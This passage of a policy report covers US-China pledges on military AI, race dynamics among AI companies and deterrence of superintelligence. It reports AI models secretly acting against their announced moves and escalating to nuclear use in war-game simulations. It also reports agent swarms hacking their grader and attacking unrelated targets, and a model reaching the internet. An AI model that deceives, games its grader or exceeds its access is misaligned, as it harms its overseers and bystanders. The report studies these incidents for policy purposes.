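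China has repeatedly delayed or cut off contact with the United States when relations were tense. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, President Jiang Zemin refused to take President Bill Clinton's call for several days, according to War on the Rocks. When a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in 2001, China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the Americans. China cut off military talks again in 2022, after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. American officials tend to assume that a hotline message deserves a fast reply, but Chinese leaders have often withheld contact to show displeasure. If a channel closes whenever relations are bad, the two sides won't be able to use it when they most need it.

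Military contacts had improved by the time of the AI agreement, though they would face a much harder test in a crisis. Stars and Stripes (2026) reports that a Pentagon official, Alvaro Smith, said in July 2026 that communication between the two armed forces was "stronger than it has been in years".

The Incidents at Sea Agreement may be a better model than the hotline because it deals with routine behaviour. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often harassed each other. The American destroyer USS *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two successive days in 1967, and in 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. In May 1972 the two navies agreed to keep their distance, not to aim guns or missiles at each other's ships in mock attacks, and to use set signals for their manoeuvres. They also met every year to review complaints.

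John Lehman, the US navy secretary for most of the 1980s, said that incidents had become far less frequent than in the late 1960s. The navies kept up their annual meetings after the invasion of Afghanistan, when Washington broke off many other contacts. Relations had also improved in the early 1970s, so the drop in incidents does not prove that the agreement worked. But captains could see at once whether the other side was following the rules, and both navies wanted to avoid losing ships. Even with the agreement in place, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in 1988 because the two governments disagreed about the right to sail there.

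China and the United States have held maritime safety talks of their own since 1998. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose copying some features of these talks for AI. They want regular meetings on a narrow subject of practical use to both sides, so that officials know each other before a crisis. EconoTimes reports that Kyle Chan of Brookings similarly suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information. The annual naval reviews support this advice, although China has suspended its maritime talks with the United States more than once.

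### Why people matter in nuclear command

The case for human control of nuclear weapons rests partly on false alarms that people caught. In November 1979 someone at the American air defence headquarters loaded a training exercise into a live computer, which then showed a large Soviet attack. In June 1980 a faulty chip produced another false warning. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system registered sunlight reflected from clouds as five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles. A machine that launched weapons whenever sensor readings passed a threshold could not have made that judgement unless its designers had foreseen the problem.

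Soviet engineers nevertheless built a system that reduced the human role, called Perimeter and known in the West as the "dead hand". According to people who worked on it, Soviet leaders could switch it on in a crisis. Sensors then monitored for the flash, shock and radiation of nuclear explosions, and the system checked whether the military command could still communicate. If it detected explosions and the command could not communicate, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would fly across the country and transmit firing orders to the surviving missiles. The designers considered a fully automatic version but kept the officers.

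Perimeter could strengthen crisis stability, because a leader who knew that his country would retaliate even if he died had less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. But it could also have turned an accidental explosion during a breakdown in communications into a nuclear war. Because the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, it could not deter an American attack.

Automation can also make a threat more believable. A leader who threatens nuclear war over a limited dispute has a commitment problem, because carrying out the threat would be disastrous for both sides. Handing the decision to a machine removes the leader's chance to back down. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested this idea in 2025 in survey experiments with British members of parliament and the British public. Participants read about a crisis in which Russia invades Estonia and makes nuclear threats. Some read that an automated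 launch system would carry out the threat, while others read about threats that left people in control or did not specify. The automated threats could make participants find the danger more credible and be more willing to back down.

This finding suggests that a government might automate its weapons to win a confrontation, even though this makes an accidental war more likely. However, the participants were reading a short scenario, and real leaders would have intelligence, advisers and far more at stake. A leader facing an automated threat might also respond by automating weapons, and then neither side could stop a war that began by mistake. A mutual promise to keep people in control would help both countries avoid this.

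Human control does not by itself prevent fatal mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's computers had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but the crew believed it was diving to attack. The opposite mistake, accepting a wrong recommendation because it comes from a computer, becomes more likely as AI does more of the analysis. To address this risk, the United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi's statement covers only the decision. It would allow an AI system to identify an incoming attack and recommend a response, leaving a president a few minutes to approve or reject it.

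### What happened when AI models ran a nuclear crisis

How much this gap matters depends partly on what an AI adviser would recommend. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three AI models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The seven scenarios included a dispute over resources, the fear of a first strike and a threat to a government's survival.

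On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both models chose at the same time from 30 options, described in words, that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne also built in accidents, in which the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told that the change was unintended.

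The next table converts Payne's percentages into counts. Each model played 14 roles, including both sides of the game against itself.

| Model | Made nuclear threats or other signals | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened all-out strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 14 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 14 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| **GPT-5.2** | 13 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

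Tactical weapons are meant for use on or near a battlefield. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, only because of the accident rule, though it had already chosen extreme actions both times. The models never used any of the eight options that involved giving something up, from a minor concession to surrender. When they backed off, they only reduced the level of violence.

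Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more likely to use tactical weapons. It used them in only one of its six roles in open-ended games but in all eight of its roles in games with a deadline. Its opponents had come to predict restraint, and some did so again just before GPT-5.2 attacked. Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time when little was at stake, but once the game reached nuclear threats it usually went further than it had announced. Its record at low stakes was therefore a poor guide to whether it would keep its word at high stakes, which is a risk for any plan to build trust through small steps.

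Payne also found that threats more often led the other side to escalate than to give way, and that conflicts sped up when both sides considered each other highly credible. These findings are a reason to doubt that automated threats would reliably make an opponent back down, though he tested AI models, while Schwartz and Horowitz tested people.

Several limitations make these results unreliable as a forecast. There were only 21 games, and the count of all-out wars depends on three cases. Deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effects of other scenario details. Every game had a clear winner, which may have led the models to treat concessions as pointless. The models also had no lives to lose and may have treated the crisis as a game. Newer models had replaced all three by late 2026 and might behave differently.

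Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues with similar results, in which AI models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis, and very sensitive to how the researchers framed it. Defence ministries are exploring AI for analysis and planning, though nobody has proposed letting a chatbot launch missiles. The simulations suggest that the AI's advice could change sharply with a detail, such as a deadline, that an official in a hurry might not think to question.

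### Can either side check the pledge?

Neither government could verify from outside that the other keeps people involved in military decisions. A launch looks the same in satellite images whether an officer or a program ordered it. An inspector would have to examine the command system's software and procedures, which are among a country's most closely guarded secrets, and engineers could change the software the day after the visit. The pledge therefore falls into Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone" for inspections.

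Governments can give some outward signs by publishing their doctrine, describing their procedures and letting foreign officers watch exercises. In December 2024 the US Congress wrote into law a policy that the use of AI should not weaken human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. A public law is more reassuring than a president's statement because a later government cannot change it quietly. China's leaders face no independent legislature, so a similar law there would be weaker evidence.

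As in Coe and Vaynman's model, the pledge can still hold without inspections if neither side gains much by breaking it. Leaders generally want to keep the power to start a nuclear war for themselves, and a machine that could start one without them would threaten them as well as the enemy. On nuclear weapons, the pledge therefore commits both countries to what they probably prefer anyway. This makes it more likely to last but also a weak signal of good intentions.

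Cheap drones are a harder case. An enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its operator, but a drone that chooses its own targets will keep working. A country would therefore gain a lot by cheating, and the cheating would be hard to detect in a single weapon. If the pledge covers such drones, they are likely to be where it fails first. It may therefore be sensible to limit the pledge to "major" actions, provided the two countries define "major".

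Even a promise that nobody can check has some uses. An officer or official who objects to an automated system can cite it, and so can other countries after an incident. It also gives the two governments a reason to discuss how their command systems work. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic and recommends looking for red lines that both sides can accept. But such a promise may not restrain the governments that make it. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention while expanding its biological weapons programme.

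There is no evidence yet that either country has changed a weapon or a plan because of the 2026 agreements. The agreements also did not slow competition in other areas. In the interview in which he announced the pledge, Bessent said that American companies needed to keep their lead over "dangerous" Chinese models. He saw no contradiction between the pledge and this competition, and there need not be one. The United States and the Soviet Union also built thousands of missiles while using the hotline.

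Many countries have joined wider declarations on military AI, but the most powerful ones have not always done so. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. About 60 countries, including the United States, supported a set of principles at a summit in Seoul in 2024, but China declined. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final declaration, and neither the United States nor China signed.

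Trump opposed global rules for AI at the Shenzhen meeting, so the United States may accept only bilateral promises for now. The US-China promises leave out Russia, which inherited Perimeter. Vladimir Putin was also in Shenzhen on 19 November, and joined Trump and Xi in declaring that nuclear war must never be fought. The three promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said that the declaration would not force any country to comply.

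## AI companies: safety promises that depend on what rivals do

AI companies face a problem similar to the one Washington and Beijing face. Each company may want everyone to test new models more slowly, but one that slows down alone can lose customers, staff and investors to its rivals. If it expects them to hurry, it may hurry too, even if it thinks hurrying is dangerous. In 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies, and then several of the companies' leaders, called for ways to slow down together.

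### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise succeeds, so the risk depends only on the winner's level of safety.

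A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. If *e* is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins and has no reason to skimp on safety.

Suppose company A has a capability of 1.2, company B has 0.9, and enmity is 1. If both know these numbers and A takes every precaution (a safety level of 1), A scores only 0.2, and B can win with a safety level just under 0.7. B prefers that gamble to a victory for A, which it values at nothing. A must therefore cut its own safety to 0.3, where B cannot win even with no precautions. A then wins, but with a 70% chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety level equals its capability lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity were only 0.5, A could keep its safety at 0.6, because B would gain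 nothing by cutting its own safety enough to overtake A.

If neither company knows any capability, even its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), where *n* is the number of companies. That is 1.5/2, or 0.75, so the risk is 25%. If each company knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level equal to that capability divided by *en* − *e* + 1, which is 2 here. A then chooses 0.6, and the risk is 40%.

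The next table gives the average chance of disaster across all the capabilities that companies might turn out to have, using the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with the maximum still at 1.5.

| | Companies know no capabilities | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two companies, enmity 1** | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| **Two companies, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| **Five companies, enmity 1** | 70% | 75% | 75% |

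A company that knows a rival is just behind has to cut safety or lose, while one that knows nothing about its position gains only a slightly better chance of winning from a small cut. But knowledge can sometimes help safety too. If company B's capability were 0.1 and both companies knew it, company A could take every precaution and still win.

In this model, the dangerous information is about capability, which companies advertise whenever they publish benchmark scores. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach. A wary company mostly needs to know how careful its rivals are, and an outsider could in principle report that without revealing who is ahead.

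This model has a single race and a single winner, whereas real companies release new AI models every few months and can lose customers after accidents. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), The Anh Han and colleagues found that when someone can win the race quickly, developers who ignore safety come out ahead at society's expense. In a longer race, society does better under some conditions if developers take more risks. If AI begins to automate AI research, as the companies expect, the industry would move closer to Han's short race.

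### What the companies promised

The safety policies of the three leading companies all refer to what rivals do.

| Policy | How rivals' behaviour matters | Limit on relaxing safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic**, February 2026 | It will delay development if it leads the race and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant | It aims to match or exceed competitors' safety efforts |
| **OpenAI**, April 2025 | It may relax safeguards if it confirms that a rival has built or released an equally dangerous model without comparable ones | It must announce the change, not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and stay "more protective than the other AI developer" |
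| **Google DeepMind**, February 2025 | Its adoption of the measures "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols" | No minimum tied to rivals' safeguards |

A conditional promise can support cooperation if it means "we will be careful as long as you are". But a company that wrongly believes a rival has relaxed its safeguards may relax its own, and the rival may then follow. OpenAI's clause limits how far this can go. If every company had the same clause and judged its rivals correctly, none could drop below the level of the least careful one. But companies may misjudge their rivals, because they can see a rival's released products but not the models it uses internally. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules, and in November it added two reviews, one before a model moves from research to use by staff and one before release.

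In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place first. It dropped that unilateral commitment on 24 February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that such commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic wrote in the new policy that if careful companies paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It instead promised to publish regular risk reports and a list of safety goals. On the day of the change, Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop its two limits on military use. Within those three days, outsiders also saw the company risk billions of dollars to keep both limits.

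Whether Anthropic's reasoning holds depends on how rivals respond to its presence in the race. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival running alone would build a powerful AI with a 20% chance of disaster. A more careful company that keeps racing wins half the time, and when it wins, the chance of disaster is 15%. If the rival's risk stays at 20%, the average risk falls to 17.5%, so racing helps. If competition pushes the rival's risk up to 25%, the average is 20% and racing makes no difference, and if the rival's risk rises above 25%, racing makes disaster more likely.

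The Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" on 18 November 2026, the day before the company first sold shares to the public. The signers, who included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February change. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November.

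The February change also made Anthropic's later promises less credible, because rivals could reasonably ask what would make the company revise those too. Rivals learn the most from a pledge to pause when a company keeps it even though pausing would put it at a disadvantage, and Anthropic withdrew this one as competition was growing. This is another example of the commitment problem, although Anthropic did announce the change openly.

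### The proposals to slow down together

The employees' letter came first, and Stan (2026) reported it on 28 July in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The number of signatures later reached 1,171. The letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), described each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because he thought the letter would help create common knowledge that coordination might be needed. Common knowledge matters in a stag hunt, where a company may race only because it expects the others to.

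On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave two reasons for slowing the growth of AI's capabilities (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had tried to hack the system that graded them and had carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that a similar swarm could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought that spending an extra year or two on making models safe could greatly reduce the danger.

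Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators access similar to its employees'. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, regardless of what its rivals did.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. Their agreement made it easier to believe that the leading companies would all prefer mutual restraint. But they gave up very little by agreeing, and a company intent on racing would also welcome a slowdown by its rivals.

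In late September, six companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and board oversight among the accord's terms. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* identifies the signers as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, and reports that the White House was considering whether to make the terms binding. Audits could help companies trust each other, but these terms do not require anyone to slow down.

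By the end of November, Amodei was asking for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the most capable models. The speed limit might mean waiting 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. The government could also block dangerous training. A law would solve the problem of being the first to slow down, because every American developer would have to do so at the same time. It would not bind Chinese companies, and Amodei still opposes a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

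Amodei also defends a kind of competition he calls a "Race to the Top". If good staff choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then often take an interest in the practice. This needs no agreement between rivals. He concedes that it works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is drawing others into a race on capabilities as well as one on safety, and that this is a poor bargain if its best safety practices are still far from adequate.

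### Would the plan protect incumbents?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when it called for a slowdown, and argues that the industry should not police itself. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that companies seeking both regulation and an antitrust exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reports that he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture".

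The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. Audits and risk assessments have fixed costs. If they cost a hypothetical $20 million a year, that would be 0.02% of revenue for a company that takes in $100 billion but 20% for one that takes in $100 million. A law could avoid most of this harm by exempting developers whose models are far behind the most capable ones.

A waiting period has nearly the opposite effect, because it applies first to whoever has the strongest model and so gives followers time to catch up. This makes it harder to explain as self-protection, but in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a smaller lead makes the leader less careful. The waiting period would therefore have to bind the followers as soon as they caught up, and the government would need to know when that happened.

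An agreement among the incumbents alone deserves the most suspicion, because they could use it to cut research spending, delay products and keep their market shares in the name of safety. Governments are more likely to accept an agreement if someone outside the industry sets the pace and can end the arrangement. Amodei opposes weakening companies' legal liability and blocking states from passing stricter laws. This is some evidence against the charge of regulatory capture, since both positions leave Anthropic exposed to lawsuits and further rules.

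### What may competitors agree?

American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors without a detailed inquiry, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harms to competition against the benefits. An agreement between AI companies to train less or release later looks much like a limit on output.

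| Action | Likely position under US law |
|---|---|
| One company decides alone to slow down | Lawful |
| Companies jointly ask the government for rules | Generally protected |
| Companies share test methods or warnings about security flaws | Usually lawful if they keep prices and product plans out of it |
| Companies write a common safety standard | Depends on its purpose and effects |
| Companies agree to delay models or limit training | High risk, even if the motive is safety |
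| Congress requires every company to wait | Lawful, since the companies need no agreement |

Safety is a weak legal defence for limiting competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that a group of competitors could not justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself was harmful. One expert cites this case in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's survey of antitrust specialists. Most respondents opposed a special antitrust exemption for AI but wanted official guidance, such as letters in which the Justice Department reviews a specific plan in advance. One respondent added that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that kept out competitors.

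AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, which the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the companies have more room to coordinate on safety than the argument about exemptions suggests. But in December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000. The agencies were working on new ones in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

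On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's first essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, arguing that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and so made subscriptions less valuable. The complaint cites the executives' public replies of 12 September and the July letter (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The plaintiffs accept that each company may decide on its own to slow down. They also accept that companies may ask for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

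Public support for an essay is weak evidence of a contract, and courts generally require more than similar behaviour by competitors. Still, the suit shows why companies find it hard to reassure one another. A precise promise, such as "we will wait 90 days if you do", would give rivals more to rely on than a vague statement, but it would also be better evidence for a plaintiff. The FTC has even challenged companies for inviting a competitor to collude when the competitor never accepted.

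### Which signals can rivals believe?

Because explicit agreements between AI companies are legally risky, each company has to judge the others by what they do on their own. The best evidence is a step that an insincere company would be unwilling to take and that someone outside the company can check.

| Signal | Cost to the company | Who can check it | Could a racing company imitate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
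| Public support for slowing down | Very little | Anyone can read the words, but nobody can check the intention | Easily |
| OpenAI's pause of some training, August 2026 | Two weeks of part of its research | Mainly its own staff | Yes |
| OpenAI's wider pause, September 2026 | 11 days of its most advanced training and testing | Mainly its own staff | Yes, if the pause is short |
| Embedded evaluators | Possible leaks and damaging reports | The evaluators, and others through their reports | Only with difficulty if access is broad |

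OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August, when it stopped some reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. The second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered training and testing of the company's most capable models. It came after a research model gained limited access to the internet. If effective computing power grows tenfold a year (an invented rate), an 11-day delay puts a company about 7% behind where it would have been. Even a company determined to win might accept that setback to fix a leak that could bring lawsuits or new regulation.

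The second pause is therefore better evidence of how OpenAI responds to accidents than of whether it would let a rival get ahead. There is no public evidence that any rival slowed down because of it. The lasting changes that OpenAI described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) are more informative, because such restrictions can slow research every day and an evaluator could confirm that they are still in place. OpenAI's most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds. Anthropic has also delayed training, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), but rivals learned of the delay from Amodei himself.

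Embedded evaluators are the strongest signal so far. In October Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, the kind of access employees have. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

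Such access is riskier for a company with something to hide, so a racing company would find it hard to imitate. METR has also shown that it will publish unwelcome findings. On 20 October it reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

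METR's work with two rivals also eases the trade-off between transparency and security. It could tell each company whether the other was keeping its safety promises without passing on technical secrets or revealing who was ahead. But it would need to be careful, because a go-between that helps competitors coordinate their plans can create its own antitrust problem. A company could also limit what evaluators see by agreeing only to a narrow scope or moving its riskiest work elsewhere. Rivals should therefore ask whether evaluators can choose what to examine and whether they can report being refused access.

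Evaluators matter more as companies keep stronger models to themselves. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. These insider accounts do not show how dangerous the models are. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

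Outsiders have no chance to test a model that a company keeps entirely in-house, unlike one given a restricted release, as Mythos was. The company can still use the model to write code and design its successor, so it may be racing faster than its product launches suggest. Amodei's proposed waiting period targets this internal use, and checking compliance would require someone inside the company who can see which models it is using to build the next one.

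## Superintelligence: could a leading state reassure the others?

Foreign governments know even less than rival companies about the models that AI developers keep in-house. If each of those models helps build a stronger one, a country could reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work) before its rivals realize it is close. Those rivals may fear that the country would then have a decisive strategic advantage, giving it lasting power over them all.

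In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe two degrees of dominance. A state with the lesser degree could wreck a rival's power grid or defeat its conventional forces, but the rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state with the greater degree, a "strategic monopoly", would not have to fear retaliation. They think superintelligence could bring such power by speeding up all military invention at once.

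A rival that expects this has the motive Fearon described for a preventive attack, because no promise made today would bind a state once it became all-powerful. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several reasons to doubt that anyone would attack over AI. Policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a programme, and both leading AI countries have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a state might take a similar risk if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly. Even a mistaken fear of a disarming strike could make a government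 quick to fire in a crisis.

### Could AI undo nuclear deterrence?

To gain a strategic monopoly, a state would need a way round its rivals' nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence good enough to stop any missiles that survived a first strike. It could also create deceptions so elaborate that a government would not understand what was happening to it.

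In his chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that countermeasures would defeat such efforts. An attacker would have to destroy every submarine, launcher, bomber and hidden store at about the same time, without a rehearsal. Suppose a country has 200 nuclear weapons and an attack has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently. The chance of destroying all 200 is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%. At 99.9% per weapon it is 82%, which still leaves nearly one chance in five that at least one weapon survives. The attacker could not know which figure was right, because it could not test the whole plan.

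The defender can also make the task harder by building decoys, keeping bombers in the air, disconnecting its launch systems from outside networks, or moving submarines into lakes that enemy navies cannot reach. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a bomb smuggled into a city. Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. Fearon adds that economic growth from AI would not change this much, since the United States cannot safely invade North Korea even though the American economy is already far larger.

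One objection is that the weapons might not fail independently, since a single cyberattack on the command system could disable them all. Fearon replies that the effect would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Rendall and colleagues object that guessing what a superintelligence could not do may be like gorillas wondering how people might defeat them. But if AI could do anything, no policy would help, and even a brilliant weapon design needs factories, trained crews and time.

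Fearon's argument is more convincing for the years that governments can plan for. But some of his countermeasures are dangerous, such as hiding bombs in a rival's cities or launching missiles that nobody can call back. Deterrence could therefore survive while crisis stability got worse. His argument also doesn't apply to countries without nuclear weapons.

### When does a rival become too afraid?

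A rival's fear depends on its estimates of three probabilities: that a decisive advantage is possible, that the leading state will get it, and that this state would abuse it. Multiplying them gives the danger as the rival sees it. The numbers here are invented.

| | Doubtful rival | Alarmed rival |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that such an advantage is possible | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Chance that the leader gets it, if so | 0.5 | 0.9 |
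| Chance that the leader then abuses it | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **Danger** | **3%** | **21.6%** |
| Highest chance of abuse that keeps the danger to 5% | 50% | about 7% |

Both rivals have the same opinion of the leader's character, but the alarmed one estimates the danger to be seven times as high. To bring that estimate below 5%, the leader would have to convince that rival that the chance of abuse was below about 7%.

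The 5% limit would make sense if the rival rated the harm to itself at 100 from domination and 5 from launching a preventive attack, and was certain the attack would succeed. If the attack had an even chance of success, the limit would rise to 10%. With a one-in-five chance, it would be 25%, and even the alarmed rival would hold back. Protecting data centres can therefore prevent an attack without changing what anyone thinks of the leader.

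Karl Mueller, who also contributed to Kreps and colleagues' collection, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) cites an essay in which Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and hoped for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. A Chinese official who read the essay could reasonably raise all three estimates.

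Sarah Kreps argues that the long period of uncertainty before superintelligence is the most dangerous, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that speed leads developers to cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument also works only if the truth is reassuring, because clear evidence that a decisive advantage was possible would alarm a rival that had doubted it.

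### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues want to turn the threat of attack into a source of stability. Under what they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), each power would threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through AI. It might secretly degrade a training run, then launch open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres. Because every state would expect sabotage, none would make such a bid. They believe MAIM already describes the situation between the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they recommend announcing the steps of escalation in advance, building data centres far from cities and making them more transparent to rivals.

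The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but nuclear retaliation follows an event that nobody could miss. A saboteur has to act before the dangerous system exists, on evidence about a training run that may look like work on any company's next product. Suppose one large training run in 50 is a bid for dominance, and intelligence agencies flag 90% of those runs but also 10% of the others. About five alarms in six would then be false, so a state that acted on every alarm would usually be attacking a nuclear-armed country by mistake.

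In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), stability depends on each side being able to see and sabotage the other's projects. Its examples of past sabotage include American and Israeli cyberattacks that delayed Iran's nuclear programme but did not end it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that AI projects may become very resistant to cyberattack and other covert sabotage. The threat of sabotage would then rest on missile strikes alone, a situation they consider dangerously unstable.

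States could keep MAIM working by leaving their data centres open to sabotage, much as the superpowers left themselves open to missiles when they restricted missile defences in 1972. But poor security would also let spies and criminals steal the models, so neither companies nor governments have much reason to accept it. Mueller adds that a country may not know who sabotaged its project, which weakens any threat to retaliate, and that it could blame a rival for an accident.

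MAIM has the advantage of requiring no treaty and very little trust. Agreed thresholds and advance warning would be useful under any policy. But sabotage is a poor main safeguard because every intelligence failure could start a war.

### An agreement not to build it

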